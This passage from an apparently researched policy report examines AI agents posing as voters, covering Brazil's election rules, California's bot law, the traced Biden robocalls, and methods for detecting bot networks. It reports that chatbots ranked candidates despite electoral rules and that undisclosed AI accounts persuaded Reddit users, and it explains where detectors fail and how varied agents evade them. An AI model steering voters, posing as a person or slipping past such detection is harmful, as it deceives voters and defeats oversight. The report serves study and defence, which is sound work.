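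Article 9-E covers platforms, which are easier to find. Since 2024, it has made them jointly liable in civil and administrative proceedings if they do not "immediately" take down certain content and accounts during the election period. This includes hate speech, false claims that threaten the integrity of the election, and synthetic content that breaks the court's rules. Under the 2026 amendment, once a court has ordered a platform to remove something and the platform knows of the order, it must also remove identical or "substantially equivalent" posts without a new order. The court can also alert other platforms.

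A complaint that reached the TSE shows how parties hope to use these powers. It concerned an unlabeled AI-generated post with a figure resembling Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, who was then preparing to run for president. The complainant asked for removal, a ban on reposting, preventive warnings to other platforms, and blocking by hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a platform recognize copies of a file automatically. Hashes work well when many accounts repost one video, but they do little against an agent that words every post differently, because somebody would have to judge which posts are equivalent to the one the court banned.

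Boselli and colleagues point out that Article 9-E doesn't specify when the duty to act "immediately" begins. It could begin at publication, when the platform learns of the problem, after a private complaint or after a court order. Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that platforms are generally liable if they ignore a private notice, but it left election rules to the TSE, so the ruling doesn't settle the question.

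Boselli and colleagues are also unsure how Articles 9-E and 38-A fit together. Under Article 9-E, platforms are expected to take down accounts in a range of dangerous cases, but Article 38-A lets them delete profiles "only" if these are false or automated. A platform that finds a real person spreading prohibited content might therefore break Article 38-A by deleting the account and Article 9-E by keeping it. The articles also use four different words for taking an account down, and Boselli and colleagues can only guess that two of them mean temporary measures and two permanent ones. They object to the wording rather than the goal, and consider Article 38-A better than the court's first draft, which would have allowed the removal of fake accounts that had done nothing else wrong.

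### How the chatbots answered

The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported that in mid-April, six weeks after the court approved the rules, chatbots were still telling Brazilians who the best candidate was. Bahia Notícias' *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores* describes a test that month by the Observatório IA nas Eleições, a project of Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab. Researchers gave five chatbots the same 14 prompts. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek readily ranked the presidential hopefuls. Meta AI sometimes avoided a direct ranking, but it changed the order of the names from one answer to the next. Carla Rodrigues, the project's coordinator, said technical limits alone could not explain the results and blamed poor implementation by the companies.

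Aláfia Lab had asked the court to adopt the rule, so it had an interest in how companies followed it. But a separate study reached similar conclusions with more detailed figures. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, tested seven chatbots in May for *Boca de IA* (2026) and compared the answers with those it had collected in March, before the rules took effect. The researchers opened a new free account on each service and a new conversation for each of 12 prompts. They asked who was running for president, whom to vote for, who would be the best president, and who would be the best governor in each of five states. Three more prompts asked for the best presidential candidate on crime, health and the economy, and the last asked whether Brazil's voting machines are reliable.

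The table gives the share of answers that ranked or prioritized candidates.

| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

The whole increase in the average comes from Meta AI, so it is weak evidence that the rule backfired. The average of the other six chatbots fell slightly, from 77 to 74 percent. Meta had replaced its Llama model with a new one, Muse, in early April, and ITS Rio suggests that this may explain the change. The samples are also small. The May percentages are consistent with 11 answers per chatbot, in which case a single answer moves a score by nine points. Overall, the results show no clear effect on the group as a whole after two months of the rule.

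Because no court had interpreted the provision, ITS Rio counted any ranking as a violation, whatever the criterion. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how often chatbots told people how to vote. In one answer the study reproduces, Claude declines to name a best candidate, saying the decision belongs to the voter, and then lists the contenders with their poll results.

Other answers went further. When asked about crime, Grok offered a "practical recommendation" and named Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best proven record of reducing violence in a state. When the researchers asked who would be the best governor of São Paulo, Perplexity called Tarcísio de Freitas "the strongest name" and cited his 82.5 percent odds on a prediction market. DeepSeek refused to answer the same question and referred the user to the electoral courts, which shows that a chatbot can comply with the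 rules.

However, a company can't guarantee that its chatbot will comply every time. OpenAI told the court in August that the same prompt can produce different answers, which also weakens a study that asked each question once. A regulator would have to decide how many bad answers in a thousand amount to a violation.

Detection worked in these tests. Brazil's federal prosecution service, the MPF (2026), signed a cooperation agreement with ITS Rio under which prosecutors receive the chatbot reports and contact any AI provider that has broken the rules. The May report is in one of their case files. Contacting a company falls well short of penalizing it, however, and all these tests took place before the official campaign began on August 16, so they can't show how the chatbots behaved in the last weeks before the vote.

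### The Bolsonaro avatar

On July 25, an AI-generated avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro addressed the Liberal Party's national convention in a synthetic voice. Bolsonaro, who had received a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt, was under house arrest, according to *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go* (Ribeiro, 2026). The avatar urged the audience "to open arms" for his son Flávio and backed Flávio's run for president, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026). Investigators did not have to find out who was responsible, because the party had shown the avatar at its own event.

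Article 9-C seemed to fit, because it forbids deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown has authorized them. Earlier in the year, the TSE (2026) had considered a candidate's AI-made videos of Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo declaring their support. It held that the ban is objective, meaning that faking content for electoral purposes violates it without proof that the content could mislead a voter.

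On September 1, the court voted four to three not to punish Flávio Bolsonaro. The majority found that the avatar was meant for a private event before his candidacy was official, and was not an advertisement for public airing, WHIO reported. Separately, the court voted five to two to adopt a definition of a deepfake. Ribeiro writes that the definition did not cover the avatar, even though it was the most talked-about deepfake of the election.

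The judges were still deciding what a central term meant about a month before the first round on October 4. Boselli and colleagues had warned in their analysis of the resolution that the court had no settled definition. The term could cover any artificial image or voice, or only those that also seem authentic. A campaign planning its own avatar in August could not have known which definition the court would adopt. The exception for private events may also prove generous, since a party has little need to broadcast an avatar if the audience at an event can film it and share it.

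A defeat might not have cost Flávio Bolsonaro much. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.610* (2019) sets the fine for campaigning too early at 5,000 to 25,000 reais (roughly $1,000 to $5,000), or the cost of the advertising if that is higher. A candidate who benefits from someone else's advertising pays only if there is proof that he knew about it beforehand. Toffoli said in July that politicians who abused AI would lose their seats, which is a far stronger deterrent than a fine but works only on candidates who win.

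### Compliance plans and robot accounts

Article 125-B requires internet companies to tell the court how they will follow the rules, with measurable indicators and deadlines. The TSE (2026) published the details on July 30. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) is dated August 16, the day the campaign began, and X's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) and Telegram's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) also have public versions. Boselli and colleagues had feared that the plans might stay secret and become a formality, but the court's ordinance divides them into public and restricted parts. OpenAI's public version still has several passages blacked out.

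OpenAI's plan centers on ChatGPT and limits what the company accepts responsibility for. Its safeguards on election content apply to what ChatGPT generates, and OpenAI says it can't take responsibility for material that outside apps display inside ChatGPT. It takes a similar position on ChatGPT Sites, a feature launched in Brazil in July that lets users build and publish websites. OpenAI considers the user the publisher and sees its own role as similar to a web host's. If a campaign used the feature to publish a page full of invented endorsements, OpenAI would consider the campaign responsible for moderating it.

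These limits are reasonable for a host, but they mean the company's promises don't cover everything an agent does. Telegram's measures apply to its public communication functions. An open-weight model that someone runs on a private computer has no provider to file a plan.

Ordinary citizens could help with detection. From August 16 the court accepted reports of irregular campaign material through an app called Pardal, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). An expert quoted in the article warned that false content often spreads faster than institutions can respond. The app also depends on users noticing something irregular, which is difficult when a fake voter closely resembles a real one. Tracing who runs the fake accounts is even harder. In a July interview with Correio Braziliense (2026), another expert said that artificial agents were becoming convincing participants in public debate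 and that very little was known about who operates them or whose interests they serve.

The tests, rulings and plans described here all came before the October vote. They include no totals for robot profiles removed, cases brought under Article 38-A, times judges reversed the burden of proof, or penalties paid. It is therefore still unclear whether the rules made fake voters rarer in Brazil.

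## Bot disclosure laws and rules on AI phone calls

California has required some bots to identify themselves since July 2019. Phone carriers must vouch for the caller ID on calls they put onto the network and help investigators trace illegal calls. After the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire in January 2024, federal investigators identified the man responsible within 17 days. Linvill and Warren never learned who ran the 686 fake voter accounts they found on X that year.

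### California's bot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an "automated online account" where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" do not come from a person. Using one to communicate with someone in California is illegal if the operator meets three conditions:

- He intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity.
- His purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication.
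- He is trying to sell something or to influence a vote in an election.

An operator who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

The volunteer whose agent posted 200 replies in a weekend is probably safe, because most of the activity on her account over the years has been her own. The operator of a fake network might try to avoid the law the same way by typing some of the posts himself, and the law does not specify how many he would have to type.

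The second condition is a bigger obstacle. A bot that poses as a voter and writes that taxes are too high misleads readers about who is speaking, but it is hard to say that it deceives them about the content. A prosecutor would have a better case against a bot that wrote "as a mother of three, I'm voting for her", because the message itself contains a false statement. An undisclosed bot that only argues may well be legal. The condition probably makes the law easier to defend in court, but it leaves out much of what bots posing as voters do.

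The law doesn't specify a penalty or an enforcer. Public prosecutors would have to rely on California's general Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they have lost money or property, and a voter who argued with a bot usually hasn't. The 2024 network posted more than 130,000 times. If every post had broken the law and counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would have been $325 million, but prosecutors would first have had to find someone to sue.

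The law does little to help investigators find a bot. It imposes no duty on companies that run online platforms, including web hosts and internet providers. For example, it doesn't require X to look for bots, label them or record who operates them. Investigators can demand any information a platform has, but the platform may have very little.

### Later disclosure rules

In 2025 California legislators tried to update the 2018 law with the California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025), which would have added a definition of generative AI. The bill passed the state Assembly, but a Senate committee shelved it on August 29, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The 2018 law's definition of a bot covers accounts automated with any kind of software, so an operator can't escape it by switching models.

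It is less clear whether the 2018 law covers text messages. It applies to communication "online", defined as appearing on a public-facing website or application, and a private text doesn't obviously appear on one. NPR nevertheless counts California among the states with a first-message rule for campaign texts. New Jersey may soon require campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to give voters information about an election. A first-message rule is much easier to enforce than a rule about intent, because the voter can show the message to a regulator. But the rule applies to campaigns, which a regulator can find anyway.

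Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that deals directly with people to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The duty applies regardless of the provider's intent, and the act set August 2, 2026 as its starting date. An inspector could test a commercial campaign chatbot by opening a conversation and looking for the notice. Someone who builds a network of fake voters from an open-weight model can leave the notice out, and the inspector would have to find that person before enforcing the rule.

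### How Steve Kramer made the Biden call

Steve Kramer, a longtime political consultant, arranged the New Hampshire robocalls in three days. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone carriers, describes how he did it in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), based on emails, texts and an interview with him. On Friday, January 19, Kramer wrote to Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, seeking a Sunday-night call to roughly 25,000 people. At 8:57 on Saturday morning, he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made the recording with ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

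Kramer also chose a false caller ID. A political committee was urging New Hampshire Democrats to write in Biden, since he was not officially running there. Kramer found the committee's treasurer, a former chair of the state party, in its federal filings and told Voice Broadcasting to display the treasurer's number. He later explained that people are more likely to answer a call from their own state. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, two days before the primary, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls telling voters to "save your vote for the November election".

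In this case, software imitated the voice and people did everything else, so no AI agent took part. The case therefore shows how well investigators can trace a message through the phone network, but not whether they could prove that an agent had sent it.

### Call authentication and traceback

Phone carriers have two systems that help with false caller IDs. One, known as STIR/SHAKEN, authenticates calls as they enter the network. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) against Lingo Telecom, a carrier based in Michigan, explains how it works. With some exceptions, carriers have had to use it on their internet-based networks since June 30, 2021. The carrier where a call starts attaches a digitally signed statement of how much it knows about the caller:

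- Level A means that the carrier can identify its customer and has verified the customer's connection to the number on display.
- Level B means that it can identify the customer but hasn't verified the number.
- Level C means that it has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came in from abroad.

The signature is sent with the call, and a certificate shows which carrier signed it. The receiving carrier can use the attestation level, along with other information, to decide whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious.

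The other system, traceback, works backward from a call that someone has received. Carriers keep records of the calls they handle, including the time, the two phone numbers and the company that passed the call to them. An investigator asks the recipient's carrier which company passed it the call, then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the carrier where the call entered the network. That carrier names its customer. An industry body, the Industry Traceback Group, conducts these traces under a 2019 law.

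In New Hampshire, the former party chair complained to the state attorney general's office at 9:11 on the morning after the calls. The investigation then went through four companies and people:

1. The Industry Traceback Group found that Lingo was the first carrier in the path of 3,978 of the calls.
2. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation.
3. Life said that Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, had used its equipment to send the calls.
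4. Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer. Life identified him in its response to an FCC subpoena on February 7.

Nobody had to analyze the voice to get this far.

The authentication system did much worse. Lingo had signed all 3,978 calls at level A, although neither its customer nor Kramer had any right to the number. Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had done this by mistake, but later said it had relied on a one-page form from 2021. On that form, Life had ticked a box to certify that it would identify its customers and had a verified connection to their numbers. The FCC concluded that a carrier can't meet its duty with a form that shifts all responsibility to the customer. The false signatures had made other carriers less likely to block the calls.

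The call records left some doubt about the number of calls, though finding Kramer didn't require an exact count. Just before the FCC published its notice, Lingo said it had signed 13,235 such calls, more than the 9,581 that Life had reported in total. The FCC hadn't had time to check the new figure and based its proposed fine on 2,000 calls it had verified.

### The fines, the trial and the lawsuit

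Before proposing a fine, the FCC ordered Lingo on February 6 to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told every other American carrier that they could refuse all of Lingo's calls without liability if Lingo failed to act within 48 hours. Lingo responded the next day. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine in May, or $1,000 for each verified call, and Lingo agreed in August to pay $1 million, according to WBUR (2024).

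Kramer confirmed receiving the FCC's notice but gave no substantive answer. In September the commission fined him $6 million, about $626 per call, for using misleading caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm. On February 8, 2024, after the calls, the FCC confirmed that restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. Kramer's case didn't depend on that ruling, because his message was prerecorded. The ruling matters more for AI agents that talk with voters live, because their speech isn't prerecorded.

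The criminal case ended in the acquittal described earlier. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that prosecutors had brought 11 charges of voter suppression, each punishable by up to seven years in prison, and 11 of impersonating a candidate. Kramer had admitted arranging the calls, so the dispute at trial was over what the law covered. His lawyers disputed the status of the primary and pointed out that the message never gave Biden's name.

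The League of Women Voters and three people who received the call also sued Kramer and the three companies. The companies settled, but Kramer never responded, and in October 2025 a magistrate judge recommended a default judgment against him. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that the acquittal didn't protect him, because the civil claims rested on different statutes and required a lower standard of proof. But a court treats the allegations against an absent defendant as true, so the judgment is weak evidence of how a contested case would have ended.

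The three voters had all recognized the call as a fake and voted anyway. They could still recover money because the statutes set fixed damages of $500 under federal phone law and $1,000 under each of two New Hampshire laws. The magistrate judge recommended tripling the total to $7,500 per voter because Kramer had acted deliberately. The same award for each of the 9,581 calls would have totaled about $72 million. Kramer was liable even though he hadn't dialed any numbers, because the companies that placed the calls had acted for him.

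In November 2025, the district court ordered Kramer to pay the $22,500. He said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Nothing reported since then suggests that he has paid or that the federal government has sued him to collect the FCC's fine.

So far, ignoring the fine has been legally safe. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system of fines, but only because the fines aren't binding on their own. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that someone who refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins. In that suit, the defendant can have a jury, and the FCC's findings get no deference. No interest accrues in the meantime. The department has five years from the FCC's order to sue, which in Kramer's case means until September 2029.

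Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) points out that the fine is effectively unenforceable if the Justice Department decides not to sue. That decision could depend on the department's resources, priorities or unrelated policy concerns. Loyaan Egal, who co-wrote the paper, headed the FCC's enforcement bureau when it sent Lingo the February 2024 letter.

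Authorities detected the calls, traced them to Kramer and were able to reach him, but their efforts to penalize him still mostly failed. Kramer was a consultant and had no license to lose. Lingo, as a carrier, needed other carriers to accept its calls, and the phone companies in the Supreme Court case argued that no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator".

### What the phone rules depend on

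The investigation succeeded because Kramer couldn't reach voters without a phone carrier. Carriers' records showed where each call came from, and the FCC could demand answers from every company in the chain and threaten the one that had let the calls in. California's bot law has no equivalent to the carriers, their records or the FCC's powers over them.

Even with these advantages, the phone rules haven't made illegal calls rare. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that Americans still receive billions of illegal robocalls every month, and that state attorneys general want the FCC to strengthen one of its main tools against them. Kramer was also unusually easy to identify and punish because he lived in the United States, hired a commercial vendor, left a trail of emails and openly admitted what he had done. A caller abroad who went through several small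 carriers would be harder to identify and much harder to punish.

The trace also came too late to help voters. They voted two days after the calls, and the FCC didn't get Kramer's name until 15 days after the vote. The best chance to prevent the calls was on Sunday evening, when Lingo could have checked whether its customer was allowed to use the number.

Relying on one agency is also risky because the agency can reverse its position. On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political organizations call cellphones with artificial or prerecorded voices without first getting consent. The group argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, according to Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy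 group, warned that it would weaken a major deterrent just before an election. By October 20, after the comment period had closed, an FCC spokesperson had said the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

The request concerned consent, so granting it would not in itself have legalized false caller IDs or stopped investigators from tracing illegal AI calls. But investigators would have had to pick those calls out from many more legal ones.

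### Texts, web chat and social accounts

Texting is the channel most similar to phone calls. The signatures described above cover voice calls, and the FCC's 2024 ruling is about artificial voices, which texts don't have. But a text from a campaign's AI agent passes through a phone carrier and usually through a vendor such as Convos. An investigator could often trace the number to the vendor and then to the client, much as the FCC traced calls from Lingo to Kramer.

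It would be harder to prove that an agent wrote the messages. Suppose a voter in North Dakota complains that the "volunteer" who texted her was a machine. The carrier's records can show when each message was sent but not whether a person or a model wrote it. Replies within seconds at three in the morning would suggest a machine, though a defendant could say that volunteers were using prepared answers. The investigator would need the vendor's logs, and the phone rules don't require the vendor to record who or what wrote each reply.

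In their 2023 essay *Who's accountable for AI usage in digital campaign ads*, Schneier and Sanders proposed that the FCC extend its authority over peer-to-peer political texting, in which a person nominally sends each message, to interactive AI. They also wanted Congress to give the agency power over campaign chatbots on the web and in apps. The FCC could then require vendors to record which replies came from a model. That would work for companies with paying clients and an office, but a campaign that ran its own agent on a few prepaid phones would have no vendor for investigators to question.

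Web chat has no chain of carriers to follow, because a program on the site answers the visitor directly. If the site belongs to a campaign, a regulator already knows the principal and can test the chatbot by talking to it, as researchers did in Brazil. If the site is anonymous, an investigator can ask the hosting company and the firm that registered the web address who their customer is. A false name and a prepaid card could end the search, and California's bot law does not require the host to prevent this.

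An investigator who tried to repeat the New Hampshire trace on social media would soon get stuck. If she started with one of the 686 fake voters on X, the platform may be able to tell her which email address was used to open the account and which internet addresses it connected from. But if the operator used a VPN, as the Russian operators in OpenAI's report did, those internet addresses belong to the VPN company, which may be in another country and may have kept no record of which customer was using them. Even if it did keep a record, that could lead only to a rented server running an open-weight model, with no model provider to ask. Phone carriers have to say who handed them a call, but platforms, VPN companies and server hosts have no comparable duty to one another.

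Invented voters are also less likely to lead to complaints, because no real person's identity has been misused. The New Hampshire investigation had help from a person whose number Kramer had misused and who objected the next morning. The researchers who found the 2024 network had no such person to help them, which is one reason they had to rely on mistakes made by its software.

A legislature could try to create a system for social platforms like the one for phone calls. The nearest equivalent of a call record would be an agent identifier, a verifiable label that ties an agent's actions to a registered operator. Such a system could fail the way Lingo's form did. If a platform only asked users to tick a box saying they were human, its labels would be about as unreliable as Lingo's signatures. To make the labels reliable, the platform would have to check who was behind each account and turn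 away those it couldn't verify. A phone carrier already has a customer to bill for each number, but many social accounts belong to people who have never given the platform their real names. An identification rule strict enough to stop fake voters would affect them too.

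## Detecting accounts run by AI agents

An investigator who finds a suspicious account on a social platform can't ask a carrier who passed it on. She has to start with what the account does: what it posts, when, and which other accounts it resembles. Researchers have built three kinds of detector that use this material:

- An account classifier takes in one account's profile, activity and connections. It puts out a score for how likely the account is to be a bot.
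- A machine-text detector takes in a piece of writing and puts out a score for how likely it is that a language model wrote it.
- A coordination detector takes in the activity of many accounts and puts out groups whose members behave more alike than independent people usually do.

None of these outputs identifies a principal. A coordination detector also doesn't show whether software is involved. This limitation matters less under a rule against posing as many separate voters than under a ban on agents.

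### Account classifiers

To build an account classifier, a developer collects examples of human and automated accounts and trains a model to tell them apart. The model learns from features such as how often an account posts, how many forums it uses and who replies to whom. Such classifiers work well against older bots. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 11 detectors on a 2015 collection of fake Twitter followers, and every one was at least 95 percent accurate.

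They then built a harder test from 1,907 real accounts on six Reddit news forums and 1,000 simulated accounts run by agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini model. The agents' goal was to spread disinformation about two wars and US politics while also discussing other news. Each agent had a persona and a memory, and chose which posts to answer. The agents ran only in a simulation, so nobody on Reddit interacted with them.

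The four classifiers that relied on account statistics were right 71 to 78 percent of the time, a modest improvement over the roughly 66 percent they would have achieved by calling every account human. A detector that relied on the text of the posts scored 51 percent. The best result, 89.9 percent, came from a method that also used the network of replies between accounts.

However, the best result probably overstates how well detection would work in practice. The human comments came from an archive, so no person in the data ever replied to an agent, and a classifier could use the missing replies as a clue. On a real platform, people would answer a convincing agent. When Qiao and colleagues reversed some of the reply links to imitate this, performance fell at first but recovered when they reversed many more.

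Detectors are also limited by their training examples, because someone has to identify correctly which accounts are bots. Qiao and colleagues cite an earlier test in which crowd workers labeled social spam bots correctly less than 24 percent of the time. A simulation supplies reliable labels, but only for the kinds of bots its designers thought of. These labeling problems help explain why published detection figures vary so much. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy above 98 percent in some controlled tests, but also a study in which up to 29.6 percent of bots enhanced with language models escaped detection. A regulator told that a product is "98 percent accurate" should ask which bots the seller tested it on.

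### Machine-text detectors

Some machine-text detectors look for statistical regularities in the writing, and others look for a watermark, a hidden signal that a model's owner builds into its output. Watermarking requires the owner's cooperation, and nobody can make the operator of an open-weight model keep the watermark in place.

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, tested text detectors on a real network. They began by searching Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts. ChatGPT often used the phrase when refusing requests, and carelessly run bots sometimes posted it. The researchers checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's answers, so the phrase alone did not reliably identify bots.

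Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. Yang and Menczer followed those links and found 1,140 accounts that mostly promoted cryptocurrency. The leading text detectors could not reliably tell these accounts from human ones, but the accounts' connections to one another distinguished them. On average, each followed about 13 others in the network. Any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group with a shared interest in AI.

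Short posts are especially hard to classify because they contain so little evidence. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ran two detectors on 223,775 Reddit comments. One of them, Fast-DetectGPT, could reliably recognize comments from only one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper used the scores to compare whole communities, which can be useful even when many individual scores are wrong. An election authority could use the same approach to learn whether machine-written comments were becoming more common in political forums, but not to accuse any particular commenter.

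Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not be enough to establish whether an AI agent runs an account. It would flag the volunteer with the 200 replies, who runs an agent, but also a voter who only uses a chatbot to translate her posts.

### Can people tell?

People are poor at recognizing AI text when they have only the text to judge by. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people did so with 50 to 52 percent accuracy, hardly better than chance.

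An experiment by University of Zurich researchers suggests that people do no better in a live political argument. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite counterarguments. The researchers said they had used 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 "deltas", which users give to comments that change their view.

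The researchers wrote in their draft paper that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments", as Live Science reported in *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The forum found out because the researchers told its moderators in March, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told users on April 26, and Reddit banned the accounts, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments.

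This is weaker evidence than a detection test, because nobody asked users to look for bots, and someone who suspected one may have ignored it. The accounts were also only semi-automated, so they may not have been full agents. Still, the forum's users are practiced at examining arguments, and they had about four months to notice the accounts. The deltas also show that people respond to convincing AI accounts, so the lack of replies that helped classifiers in the *BotSim* test would be a poor clue here.

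People who are actively looking for AI tend to make the opposite mistake and label real content as AI-made. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reports this systematic bias in a Reddit community that judges whether media are real. An election authority that asked the public to report suspected agents could expect to miss many agents and receive many complaints about real people.

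### How coordination detectors work

A convincing fake voter may look ordinary by itself, but a principal who runs hundreds of them may leave similarities between the accounts. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method for finding such similarities. An investigator first decides what independent people would rarely do alike, such as posting the same set of unusual images, and excludes accounts with too little activity to compare. The method then has four steps:

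1. Link each account to its traits. A trait can be an image, a hashtag, a shared post or a time of posting. Rare traits can count for more than common ones, since it means little that two people mention the same celebrity.
2. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is. One simple measure divides the number of traits two accounts share by the number that either of them has. If one account posted 20 images, another posted 25, and 15 were the same, the similarity is 15/30, or 0.5.
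3. Keep only the strong links, for example the top 1 percent.
4. Extract the clusters, meaning groups of accounts that the remaining links join together, directly or through other members.

The investigator doesn't need labeled examples of bots. But if she always keeps the top 1 percent of links, she will find some "most similar" accounts even where everybody is honest. Pacheco and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the clusters by hand.

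A test of the method on tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections linked accounts that had used the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. On October 22 this produced 32 groups. The largest had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The posts were automated and coordinated, but they came from people who wanted stricter gun laws and had chosen to use the app.

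Personal agents could make such cases common. If an advocacy group gave 400 supporters the same agent with the same talking points, a coordination detector would probably group their accounts together. One person or group posing as 400 voters might produce a similar cluster, so an investigator would need other evidence to tell the two apart.

Genuine grassroots activists have always coordinated, agreeing on hashtags and sharing one another's posts. Pacheco and colleagues state that their method does not reveal a group's intent or whether it is authentic. They could check three of their five case studies against bot-classifier scores, and in two of those, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like scores.

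*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coordinated behavior from coordinated *inauthentic* behavior, Meta's term for groups of accounts that work together and mislead others about who they are. Its data include 11 million tweets about Britain's 2019 election, in which earlier researchers had labeled the most similar accounts as coordinated. The paper does not call those accounts inauthentic, because the data do not show whether they were.

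### Tests against AI campaigns

Agents can vary their wording and habits far more easily than a human troll farm can, which weakens any detector that looks for repetition. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, October 2026) reports tests of how much this matters, based on 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service on which channels broadcast to subscribers. The channels covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran.

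The researchers used an open-weight model to write campaigns around invented rumors and organizations. They added 5 to 20 fake channels at a time to a copy of the real data, without posting anything on Telegram. Most of each fake channel's posts were ordinary commentary in the style of a real channel. Because the researchers had planted the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

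Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronized posting worked only against campaigns that showed the pattern they were built to find. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It found every campaign that pushed its message frequently, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But in the two quietest campaigns, only 10 percent and 3 percent of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign, an average of one channel or fewer.

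The false alarms also fell unevenly across political groups. To catch 80 percent of the channels in one quiet campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6 percent of the ordinary channels. It flagged 27 percent of the ordinary channels aligned with Iran, 16 percent of the pro-Russian ones, 2 percent of the Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the Israeli ones. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, a detector based on shared wording instead wrongly flagged 62.5 percent of Israeli channels and 8 percent of Palestinian and Arab ones. Some groups were small, with only eight Israeli channels, so the exact rates are unreliable. But an election authority that used either detector would have to explain to one side why its supporters were flagged much more often.

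Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which language models wrote the ordinary channels' posts too. Every detector failed there. The typical simulated channel resembled its neighbors about 40 times as closely as a real one did, so a campaign no longer stood out. Some ordinary channels also repeated the campaign's claims in their own words, and the detector flagged several of those channels as members of the campaign. If voters increasingly let AI write their posts, detection on real platforms could get worse in the same way.

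As of 2025, a text classifier could still distinguish simulated Telegram posts from real ones. Given one of each, it could tell which was which 96 percent of the time. However, it had been trained on posts by the model that wrote the simulated ones, an advantage that an investigator facing an unknown operator would not have.

Agents can also coordinate without detailed instructions. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) simulated a network of 50 agents. Ten were assigned to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. The study compared three arrangements for the ten campaigners. In the first, they knew only their shared goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met periodically to propose strategies, and a separate agent combined the most popular ones into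 a plan.

Campaigners who knew their teammates were almost as effective as those who planned together. Of all the campaigners' reposts, 82 percent were of one another's content in the first arrangement, 96 percent in the second and 94 percent in the third. An investigator who seized the operator's files might therefore find only a goal and a list of names, without any order to coordinate posts.

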